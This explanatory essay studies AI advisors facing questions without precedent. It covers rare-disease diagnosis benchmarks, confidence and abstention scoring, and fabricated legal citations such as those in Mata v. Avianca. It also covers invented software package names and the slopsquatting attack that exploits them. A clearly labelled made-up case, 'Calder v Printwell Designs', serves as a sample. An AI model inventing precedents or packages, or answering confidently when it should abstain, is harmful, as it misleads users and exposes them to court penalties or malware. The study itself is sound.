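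All seven models did badly on the same four diseases, among them Castleman disease, which affects the lymph nodes. The researchers found far fewer PubMed publications on these four than on most of the others. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that models make more errors about facts that seldom appear in their training data. But acquired haemophilia also had few publications, and the models diagnosed it best of all. Another possible explanation is that the patient records for the four hard diseases contained fewer words that point to a diagnosis. A disease with little literature and distinctive signs may be easier for a model to diagnose than a better-documented one with vague signs. Nine diseases are too few to separate the two explanations.

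The researchers then had 28 doctors each diagnose five of the cases, first alone, then with a list of ten diagnoses from o1, then with o1's reasoning as well. The model helped the less experienced doctors but not the specialists. When its list left out the right disease, the doctors often did not improve, and some did worse than they had alone. Patients know less medicine than these doctors, so they have less basis for rejecting a wrong list.

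In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained much lower figures. They took 1,000 patients from a large research collection of American hospital records, used a program to find mentions of rare diseases in the notes, and had four medical students check those mentions. This left 145 patients with 120 different rare diseases and an average of 128 recorded symptoms and findings each, many more than in earlier public tests. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of five open models, ranked a patient's rare disease first in 20.3% of cases and among its top ten in 40.1%. OpenBioLLM, a related model with extra biomedical training, ranked it among the top ten in only 26.3%.

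The difference between 70.3% and 40.1% can't be used to measure how much harder American hospital notes are, because the Chinese study used stronger commercial models and gave them the admission record itself, whereas Eiz AlDin and colleagues gave theirs a list of findings that software had extracted. Their comparison of successes and failures is more useful. The models tended to succeed when a patient's findings matched the documented picture of the disease and to fail when the findings were ambiguous or uncommon for it. A rare disease in a patient with unusual findings is therefore harder to diagnose than the disease's rarity alone would suggest.

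Neither study measured confidence, but the Chinese researchers asked each model the same question five times. The more accurate models' lists often varied more from one attempt to the next, so users can't pick the better model by its consistency.

### Hard cases and newer models

Newer models still fail on difficult cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 unusual cases of real patients, and 47 of the 224 answers (21%) passed. Microsoft's Copilot and the Indian model Sarvam 105B passed 8 cases each and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 5, but with so few cases that difference could easily be chance. The researchers consider the material suitable for surgical trainees. However, the subtitle describes these as cases "where frontier multimodal models fail", so the 21% applies to a deliberately hard collection, not to unusual patients in general.

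Radiology has a longer record of such tests, which also shows how fast accuracy can change. In September 2025, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released a set of difficult scans called Radiology's Last Exam. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% and trainees 45%.

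The lab's second version, RadLE 2.0, also tests whether a model recognises when it should leave a diagnosis to a doctor. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it has 200 cases, and models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". A right answer earns points according to its confidence, a wrong one loses a matching number, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If s is the number of points at stake and p the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

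ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s

An answer with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4s on average, so the model should abstain unless its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. This scoring rule removes the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks. Unlike the Brier score, though, it doesn't reward a model for reporting its actual confidence. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses at every confidence level, a model with 60% confidence scores best by reporting 100%.

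Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 758, the highest of 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists', but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing uncertain cases to a human. Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. Open models and those specialised for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

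These are the most relevant figures on confidence in recent models, although newer versions have since appeared, and the lab had not yet published its full paper when The Decoder reported them. They also concern images, whereas users mostly bring text to an advisor.

Doctors are overconfident too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet, describes research from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital on how clinicians read X-rays. On hard cases, their diagnoses were right only about 37% of the time, yet their confidence stayed very high. An AI advisor that only imitated how sure doctors sound would also be overconfident.

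### When the right answer is missing

Researchers can remove something from an ordinary question instead of choosing harder cases. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) first asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They also counted wrong answers that a model gave with at least about 80% confidence.

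| Model | Right on original questions | Confidence on original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence with right option removed | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
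| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell more when the right option was removed. It gave about 23% of its wrong answers with high confidence, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. A user who saw only the answers would be better off with GPT-4o, while one who also saw the confidence percentages might prefer GPT-5. The figures for Llama 3 need caution, because Tahermazandarani and colleagues also report that it answered 79.8% of the questions wrong, and it can't have been confidently wrong on more than that.

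A larger problem is that the test removes the right answer but leaves the question complete. Suppose a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and offers vitamins A, D and K and "insufficient information". A model that knows the answer is vitamin C has no true option to choose, because the right reply is "none of these". The abstention rates of 15.6% to 38.2% therefore show that models often pick a wrong answer when the right one is absent. They don't measure how often models notice that a fact about the patient is missing.

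In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the right answer in place and added warnings that the details might be incomplete. With the strongest warning, GPT-5's accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.6% and its confidence from 80.9% to 79.8%. Nothing was actually missing and accuracy did not fall, so there was no reason for confidence to fall, although the researchers interpret such steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Removing a decisive symptom or test result would be a better experiment.

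A count of confident errors also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), two radiologists independently labelled the answer options of 200 radiology questions for risk. Such labels let researchers count dangerous errors separately.

Whether a model avoids a wrong answer can depend heavily on how the alternative is worded. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, replacing the right answer with one of three alternatives. On difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA, with three wrong diagnoses still on the list, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. Random guessing would have picked the alternative 25% of the time. GPT-4o chose "None of the Above"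 only about 30% of the time.

"None of the Above" is the fairest of the three tests because it is true, including for a model that can identify the missing answer. "I don't know" would be false for such a model, which may explain part of the drop from 50% to 25%. But GPT-5.2 still chose a wrong diagnosis in about three cases out of four. Even with only one wrong option on the list, the 17 models chose "I need assistance" 36% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance.

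Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit" and found that it generally grew with model size. The gap can grow because accuracy improves while abstention stays the same, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that larger models abstain less. More troubling, each wrong option added to the list reduced GPT-5.2's abstention rate three to four times as fast as its accuracy. More plausible diagnoses should make an advisor more cautious, but GPT-5.2 abstained less. Having models write out their reasoning raised abstention on the JAMA cases by an average of only 2.4 points and lowered accuracy by 2.

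GPT-5.2 was among the best models when the researchers ran these tests, but it no longer is. Multiple-choice tests also pressure a model to choose one of the listed answers, because a list implies that one of them is right. A user's open question may not create that pressure.

### When the facts have yet to come in

Patients usually ask for advice before anyone has examined them or run tests. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation by presenting 29 cases from a medical manual to 21 models in stages, with the symptoms first and the findings of examinations and tests later. At the start, each model had to give a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the symptoms. Later questions covered which tests to order, the final diagnosis and treatment.

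According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's announcement of the study, all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had the full information, but all failed at the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The second figure depends heavily on the scoring, which counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct disease and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of eight diseases correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would fail 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83% of the time, though a doctor might still find its lists useful.

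The scoring does not fully explain the weakness. In a statistical comparison of accuracy, Rao and colleagues found that models did about 21 points worse on the differential diagnosis than on the final one. They suggest that models settle too early on a single explanation, whereas doctors keep several open. This is plausible, but they did not measure confidence or have doctors answer the same questions. They also left optional reasoning settings off, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, date from 2025. Models designed for reasoning did better than the rest, so current ones with those settings on would probably do better than those in the study.

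An advisor's strong record on complete cases is therefore weak evidence of how it handles a user's first description. Neither situation quite matches the woman's. More tests could narrow down a diagnosis, but they can't supply an earlier patient's experience.

### Searching for near cases

When doctors have no published case to follow, they can sometimes find a similar one in their own hospital's records. *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) describes how a Stanford team did this for a 13-year-old girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Her kidney disease and inflamed pancreas made the doctors fear a blood clot, but drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding, and they found no guidance in the literature or from colleagues. In less than four hours, they searched the records of 98 children with lupus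 and found that ten had developed clots, which were more common among children with complications like hers. They gave her an anti-clotting drug and she had no clot, though nobody can know whether she would have had one without it.

The doctors had built a reference class for a patient the literature did not cover. The class was small, and such records can mislead when sicker patients receive different treatment. Still, the count of ten clots among 98 similar children gave the doctors better evidence than a colleague's recollection would have.

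Low and colleagues later tested whether software could do such searches, in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024). Nine doctors judged the answers of five systems to 50 clinical questions. General models of the time, such as Claude 3 Opus, gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2 to 10% of them. OpenEvidence, which retrieves published research, did so for 24%, and ChatRWD, which turns a question into a new analysis of patient records, did so for 58%. On questions that no published study had addressed, ChatRWD reached 65% and the others 0 to 9%. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes ChatRWD, and the general models are long out of date. ChatRWD's advantage still makes sense, because a program with access to patient records can sometimes do a study when there is none to retrieve.

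For the woman, a search like this could look for people with tuberous sclerosis and a liver scarred by some other disease who took an mTOR inhibitor. They would share the feature most likely to matter, though their cases would not be fully comparable to hers.

Genetics provides the best recent example of a model helping with cases that specialists could not solve. Roughly half of people with rare diseases remain undiagnosed after extensive testing. An old test result can become useful when researchers link another gene to a disease. In a NEJM AI study, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used o3 Deep Research, a reasoning model that searches the web, to reexamine 376 unsolved cases. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the procedure.

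For each patient, the team prepared a file without identifying details that listed the symptoms in standard terms and the patient's genetic variants. For each variant, the file gave its rarity, its probable effect on a protein and its classification in ClinVar, a public database. Most files also had data from both parents. The model proposed the most plausible genetic explanation and gave its evidence, and at least two team members then reviewed each proposed explanation. They counted a diagnosis only after experts had judged the variant to be a definite or likely cause of disease, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinic had informed the family.

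Doctors confirmed 18 diagnoses in 376 cases (4.8%): 10 among 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, 4 among 61 people with neuromuscular disease, 2 among 15 young people with early psychosis and 2 among 200 children who had died suddenly. Seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the team's records. These rediscoveries show that the method works, since the model reached the same diagnoses that others had reached independently. Without them, 11 of the 376 cases (2.9%) received a new diagnosis.

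Most of this success came from finding comparable cases. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful. But for one patient, the model connected a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 with the patient's symptoms and proposed that a stretch of DNA was missing. The file did not list this deletion, but sequencing confirmed it. In another case, the model attributed a patient's muscle symptoms and developmental symptoms to two different genes, although its instructions were to find a single cause. That combination was new, and the model worked from what researchers knew about each part.

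It also proposed that a change in a gene called S1PR1 might cause vitiligo, a loss of skin colour. This is the closest the study came to an unprecedented case, and laboratories have yet to test the hypothesis.

A patient can receive a diagnosis and still have no comparable cases to learn from. Kyra had had muscle weakness since she was nine, and a genetic counsellor called to tell her the cause about a week before her 28th birthday. Her disease is so rare that doctors know little about its long-term course, so an advisor could tell her very little about what to expect.

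The model's confidence scores were more informative than those in the exam study by Omar and colleagues. The team had first tested the method on patients with known diagnoses, and in one set the model found the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 cases. On these solved cases, its scores averaged 85.6 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or reported no answer. The scores were not calibrated probabilities, but reviewers could use them to decide which candidates to examine first. Part of the gap may exist simply because a model that reports no answer will give a low score. OpenAI gives no such comparison for the unsolved cases, where the scores would matter most.

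The study has other limits. Reviewers could see the model's confidence, which may have influenced them. The team did not compare the method with an ordinary reanalysis by specialists, and OpenAI helped support the research. Models now in use are newer than o3 and may do better. The researchers also did not measure how much work the false leads caused. This limit matters most for a patient who consults a chatbot alone at home, without the hospital's geneticists and laboratory to rule out false leads.

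## Legal questions without precedent, and invented analogies

An earlier medical case is evidence about what may happen to the next patient, but an earlier court case can also be part of the law. An AI advisor that invents or misreports a court decision therefore misstates the law, and a court may penalise a user who repeats the error.

### How courts use earlier decisions

Suppose a woman in Glasgow buys a design file for a mug from a website and prints it on her 3D printer. The handle snaps and hot tea scalds her. The website has closed, so she asks an AI advisor whether she can claim compensation from the designer, with whom she had no contract. The advisor finds no Scottish decision about injuries from printed designs.

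A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law that later courts have to follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, lower courts must follow even a mistaken decision by a higher court if the two cases are the same in all relevant respects. The only part of the judgment that binds them is the ruling on the disputed point, which lawyers call the ratio.

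Judges rarely state the ratio, the reasoning that binds later courts, in fixed wording, so lawyers argue about how general it is. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the manufacturer could still owe her compensation. The ginger beer could be described as a drink, an article for human use, or a thing that could injure people if its maker was careless, and only the last description comfortably fits a design file.

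A later court can also distinguish a precedent, or decline to follow it because the facts differ. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away property, and a court rules that a person who received it without paying must return it. In the next case, the recipient has used the property as security for a loan. The second court may rule that recipients who have relied on the gift in this way can keep it. It must retain all the conditions of the first ruling, and its narrower rule must still produce the same result on the facts of the first case. Even a lower court has this power, so an advisor can know a precedent's ratio without knowing whether it will decide the user's case.

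When judges face a question of first impression, where no earlier decision binds them, they usually start with any statute that applies. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products and defines a product as "goods or electricity", so a judge would have to decide whether a design file counts as goods. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the simpler example of whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

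Judges can also reason from principle. The textbook *Sample from Chapter 8 of Becoming a Critical Thinker* describes the *Thomas* case, in which a court had no precedent on whether a person can attempt a crime against a victim who is already dead. The judges analysed what "attempt", "belief" and "intent" mean and concluded that believing one is committing the crime is enough. Lawyers later cited *Thomas* as a precedent in another dispute, but the textbook argues that the same reasoning would have been valid there even if *Thomas* had never happened. An advisor can therefore still offer a legal argument without a precedent.

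Decisions and statutes from other jurisdictions can help too. A 2024 European Union directive expressly treats digital manufacturing files as products, and a Scottish judge may consider it but does not have to follow it. Foreign law is a limited guide because two legal systems can reach opposite results without either being wrong. Some countries, for example, let parents recover the cost of raising a healthy child born after a negligent sterilisation, and others do not.

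Judges use analogies when the facts fall outside the ratio of every earlier case. An analogy never binds a court, and its strength varies. If the law lets people consent to a tattoo, that is a strong argument for letting them consent to a decorative brand, because the two are similar. Boxing is a much weaker comparison for sadomasochism, although both involve deliberate injury.

These materials may still leave more than one acceptable answer. When an innocent person buys stolen goods, the original owner and the buyer have about equally good claims, and legal systems differ on who wins. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* raises this difficulty about the American judge Kevin Newsom's use of ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Asking a model what a disputed term means assumes that the term has one correct meaning. If an advisor just announces a meaning,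 the user may never learn that the other side has an argument.

### Three premises behind an analogy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, analogies can both suggest ideas and justify conclusions. To suggest an idea, an analogy only has to be worth following up. To justify a legal conclusion, it needs three premises:

1. The earlier case exists, and the court decided it as stated.
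2. The features it shares with the present case are those that justified the decision.
3. No difference between the cases defeats the comparison.

If any of these is false, the advisor has produced a confabulated analogy. The woman with the broken mug could receive one in several forms:

| What goes wrong | Example | How to discover it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Calder v Printwell Designs* (2021), a made-up name | Look up the case |
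| The case exists but the holding or quotation is false | *Donoghue* "makes manufacturers liable even if they took every care" | Read the decision |
| The shared features did not justify the decision | A copyright ruling that also concerned a design file | Read the court's reasons |
| A difference defeats the comparison | *Donoghue*, with no mention that the woman made the mug herself | Compare all the facts |

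Only the first of these errors comes to light when someone checks that the case exists.

The second error can be subtle. In *Donoghue*, the House of Lords ruled only that the woman would have a claim if she could prove what she alleged, but summaries of the case, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, often present the manufacturer as having been held liable. The dispute ended in a settlement, and no court ever established whether there was a snail. This makes little difference to most readers, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks *Donoghue* shows how much evidence a claimant needs.

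To assess the second premise, an advisor has to know why the courts decided as they did. Suppose courts have held that a woman has not validly consented to sex with a man who impersonated her husband. The same rule applies to a man who impersonated her boyfriend if the reason was that people consent to intimacy with a particular person, but not if the reason was that the deception led her into adultery, which would make the act different in kind from the one she agreed to. The facts of the two cases are equally similar whichever reason the courts had.

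A shared topic is even weaker evidence. A knife resembles a gun if the legal issue is weapons, and a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes this rule in its instructions for grading whether legal sources support an answer: "Topical overlap alone is not support." A search tool that matches similar wording can easily return a case on the right subject that doesn't support anything the advisor wants to say.

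Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned the third premise into a test. They described each case as a set of facts that favour one side or the other. A distinction is either a fact that helped the earlier winner and is missing from the present case, or a fact that helps the other side and appears only in the present case. Suppose a company won a trade-secrets case partly because it kept its files locked, and the company in the present case left its files unlocked. Its lawyers can downplay this distinction if the staff signed confidentiality agreements, because those also show an effort to keep the secret. If nothing else shows such an effort, the other side can emphasise the distinction. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

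Researchers gave six models 253 artificial pairs of cases for each task, with four facts in each case. The models were good at listing distinctions. They were right 65% to 92% of the time when judging whether a given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, but only 11% to 34% of the time when asked to find every significant distinction. The scoring was strict, since one missing or extra distinction made the whole answer wrong, and current models are stronger than those tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the researchers also supplied the relevant facts and a diagram of how those facts support each legal issue, which no user's case comes with. The models wrote more reasoning when they were wrong than when they were right, so a long analysis is no reason to trust a comparison.

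### Invented and misreported cases in court

The best-known invented cases come from *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers represented a man suing an airline for an injury. They used ChatGPT for research and cited decisions that do not exist, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the cases instead of admitting the error.

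*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI. Its entry for *Mata* records ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. A search for the case names would have exposed the ten invented cases but not necessarily the other eight errors.

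Even that search could briefly have misled someone. Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first copied the decision's full text and added links to its citations. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added warnings.

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked four models about real American federal cases, and the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. None of the models ever declined to answer when asked whether a particular case was real. The models also often accepted false premises, such as when they were asked why a judge had dissented in a case and the judge had not. The woman with the mug could introduce a false premise by accident if she asked, "Which case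 says that designers are liable?"

These models date from 2023 or earlier, but a later check of their answers shows a continuing danger that a model will repeat a false holding when asked again. Dahl and colleagues had judged the models' statements of what real cases decided by asking a model twice and seeing whether its answers agreed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, looked up the cases for 300 of these statements and found only 42 statements correct. Since 115 of the 300 had passed the earlier test, at least 73 of those that passed were wrong. Asking a model again is therefore a poor substitute for reading the decision.

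Liu and colleagues also asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of citations that were invented, or that joined one case's name to another's reference, fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Newer models' use of more obscure cases could explain at most part of this rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases. That explanation would fit the theory that models make more errors about facts they have rarely seen. The percentages exclude real cases that the models misdescribed.

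AI tools that search real legal documents before answering invent fewer cases, but they can still misdescribe the cases they find. According to UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that tools of this kind from leading legal publishers hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it, so an answer could link to a real case and still count. The products have changed since those tests, but such errors still reach courts. Charlotin lists one invented case and two misrepresented ones in *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal*, where a lawyer used Lexis+ AI.

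The number of such decisions has grown quickly. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) lists 11 American decisions in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by 27 July, using Charlotin's database. People without a lawyer accounted for 405 of the 668 and lawyers for 256. By 10 October the worldwide total was 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI in court documents without anyone noticing a mistake.

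*A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that invented citations were the most common error in the first 719 decisions, up to December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. These counts probably understate the share of misrepresented cases, because a judge's clerk can discover an invented case in minutes but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the argument. Some decisions involve no invented case. Charlotin lists only a false quotation for *LaRoche*, in Vermont, and only three misrepresented cases for *Matter of Matos*, in which a New York court publicly censured the lawyer. No count covers real, correctly described cases that aren't similar enough to the present one. Judges reject arguments based on those cases as they would any other weak argument.

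Software that checks citations can also miss misrepresented cases. Liu and colleagues put errors into excerpts from real legal briefs and had AI agents look for them using the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. GPT-5 found all the non-existent cases, but only 83% of the misrepresented ones and 53% of the wrong page references. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. For Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, that figure was 76%, but it found only 66% of the misrepresented cases.

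Some of the false alarms came from models treating "not found" as "does not exist". The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not look up. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 66% of them false, GPT-5 25% and Claude 11%. In one instance, GPT-5 failed to find *Walters v. Benedict College* in the database, then searched the web and found another court document that quoted the case. An advisor that stops after one search may tell a user that a real precedent is fake, and the user could lose a good argument.

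### Tests on questions that courts have not settled

Few researchers have tested models on undecided legal questions, largely because there are no agreed answers to grade against. The closest approach uses disagreements between judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses appeals in which at least one judge dissented, including the five most recent split decisions of the Irish Supreme Court. Other models write arguments of varying quality for each side to test how easily a model changes its answer. This suits an advisor's situation because a user who describes a dispute usually argues for one side. But judges can split on a hard question even when it has precedent.

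*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses 30 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Law students and other models grade the quality of GPT-5.4's reasoning instead of only checking whether it predicted the result. This is a sensible way to judge answers to open questions, since a model can predict the right result for bad reasons. But these cases also have known outcomes, and many human rights cases apply settled law to new facts.

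Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, also tested whether the cases and laws that a model names affect its answer. They gave small and medium-sized open models an excerpt from an American decision and asked them to choose the correct holding from five. They then changed only the name of the precedent in the excerpt, replacing it with "Doe v. Roe". The models chose a different holding at most 22% of the time, and one never did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a good lawyer might also identify the holding from the surrounding text without the name. But it does show that a citation in an answer doesn't prove the model relied on the cited case.

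In the same work, Sadhu and colleagues asked five models whether a set of facts violated a particular human right, then reworded the question without changing its meaning and asked again. The verdict changed in 14% to 23% of cases. Someone with an unsettled question could therefore receive a confident "yes" or "no" depending on the phrasing. If an advisor's answer changes when the user rewords the question, the advisor should tell the user that the point is open.

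### New arguments and false precedents

Lawyers have good reason to object to an advisor that never goes beyond decided cases, because the law would stop developing if everyone stayed within them. When *Donoghue* reached the House of Lords, the existing cases mostly favoured the manufacturer, and two of the five judges would have rejected the claim. A cautious advisor might have told Mrs Donoghue to drop her claim. Later courts sometimes also need to reject an old analogy. English law long held that a husband could not rape his wife, and by the twentieth century nobody proposed extending that rule to unmarried couples.

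The objection is a good reason to want inventive arguments from an advisor, but it doesn't justify inventing cases. A lawyer who makes a new argument is asking the judge to take a step that no court has taken. Citing an invented precedent hides this by falsely implying that another court has already taken that step. The other side then has no real precedent to respond to, and the user cannot tell how risky the argument is. American federal courts explicitly allow lawyers to argue for extending or changing the law, so a lawyer gains little by disguising a new argument as an old one.

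The advisor should therefore label the argument as new. It can say that no court has accepted it, identify the nearest decisions and explain what a judge would have to add to them. It can also invent a case to test an idea, as law teachers do, as long as it says the case is hypothetical. Tax advisers go further and use graded terms for how likely an untested position is to succeed.

An advisor that discovers an invented case in its own answer has to reconsider every conclusion that rested on it, as well as delete the citation. According to Vaquill, the lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* removed the fake cases from a document but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The Oregon judge called this a cover-up. Some of the advisor's conclusions may survive as new arguments, but the user needs to know that they no longer rest on precedent.

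### One question, two answers

The woman with the broken mug might receive this answer:

> Yes. In *Calder v Printwell Designs* (2021), the Court of Session held that anyone who sells a design for a household object owes a duty of care to the person who prints it. Your situation is the same, so the designer is liable.

The invented case makes the answer look authoritative because it has a plausible name, a date and a real Scottish court. If the woman searches for the case, she will probably become suspicious. If the advisor had written that *Donoghue* settles the matter, she would have found a famous decision and felt reassured, even though the answer would still have been wrong.

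A better answer uses the same famous decision and says where the comparison may fail:

> I found no Scottish decision on injuries from printed designs in BAILII, a free but incomplete database of British and Irish judgments. The Consumer Protection Act covers "goods or electricity", and I found no ruling on whether a design file counts as goods. The nearest case I found is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which lets a consumer sue a careless manufacturer without having a contract with it, if nobody could reasonably have been expected to find the defect first. You could argue that a designer is in a similar position, because a buyer cannot easily tell that a handle is too thin to be safe. But the designer sold you a file, not a mug, and you could have examined the mug before you used it. The most serious difference is that you chose the plastic and the printer settings, so the designer may say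 that those caused the break. Applying the case to a designer would be a new argument, and a court could reject it. It would help to keep the broken mug, the file and a record of your settings.

The woman and her solicitor can check each premise of this answer. They can read *Donoghue* to confirm the ruling and see whether the chance to inspect the product mattered to the judges. They can also investigate the most serious difference between the cases by having an engineer print the same design in several suitable plastics. If the handle breaks every time, the designer can no longer easily blame her choice of material. If it breaks only with her settings, the comparison probably fails, and she will have learned that before paying for a lawsuit.

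## Technical problems that nobody has documented

Many technical faults have no matching report online. A company's staff may be the only people who have seen an error in its billing system, and a factory may be the only one that has connected a new controller to a thirty-year-old pump.

A model that knows little about a tool often answers from what it knows about similar ones. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving ndonnx, a little-known Python library (a collection of ready-made functions) for calculating with arrays of numbers. The researchers asked a model for code that averages each number in a series with its neighbours, and gave it documentation for the functions it needed. The model called a function named "average", which exists in NumPy, the best-known library of this kind, but not in ndonnx. This reasonable but wrong guess is a confabulated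 analogy, because the two libraries are similar but differ in this respect.

The model also used "len" to get the length of the series, which works on ordinary Python lists but not on ndonnx arrays. Python stopped at that line with an error, so a user would have found out about the missing function only after fixing it.

### Invented packages

Programmers share libraries as packages, mostly through public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish there, so an invented package name is more dangerous than an invented function. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the names of packages that don't exist and publish malicious software under those names. The next person who follows the same advice installs it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

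Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent packages. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against package registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for nonexistent packages, with 205,474 different names among them. All 16 models invented more Python packages when asked about something that had become popular within the past year.

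Models often repeat the package names they invent. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Asking again is therefore a poor way to check whether a package exists, as it is with a court decision.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models.

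| Models | Share of package names invented |
|---|---|
| Open models tested in 2024, average | 21.7% |
| Commercial models tested in 2024, average | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in 2024 | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, an open model | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

The lowest rate has not fallen since 2024, although the one open model in the newer test did about as well as the commercial ones. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking each model which packages its code needed, while Churilov took them from the code and its installation commands. Churilov also left out coding agents, which can run programs and search a registry before they answer, so the figures probably overstate the problem for people who use them. The problem is bigger for people who run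 small models on their own computers. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named without help and 11.5% with retrieval.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, so agreement between models isn't good evidence that a package exists. Attackers have been slow to exploit invented names. People registered only about 1% of them within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. For most of the names, the installation command would fail. But the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

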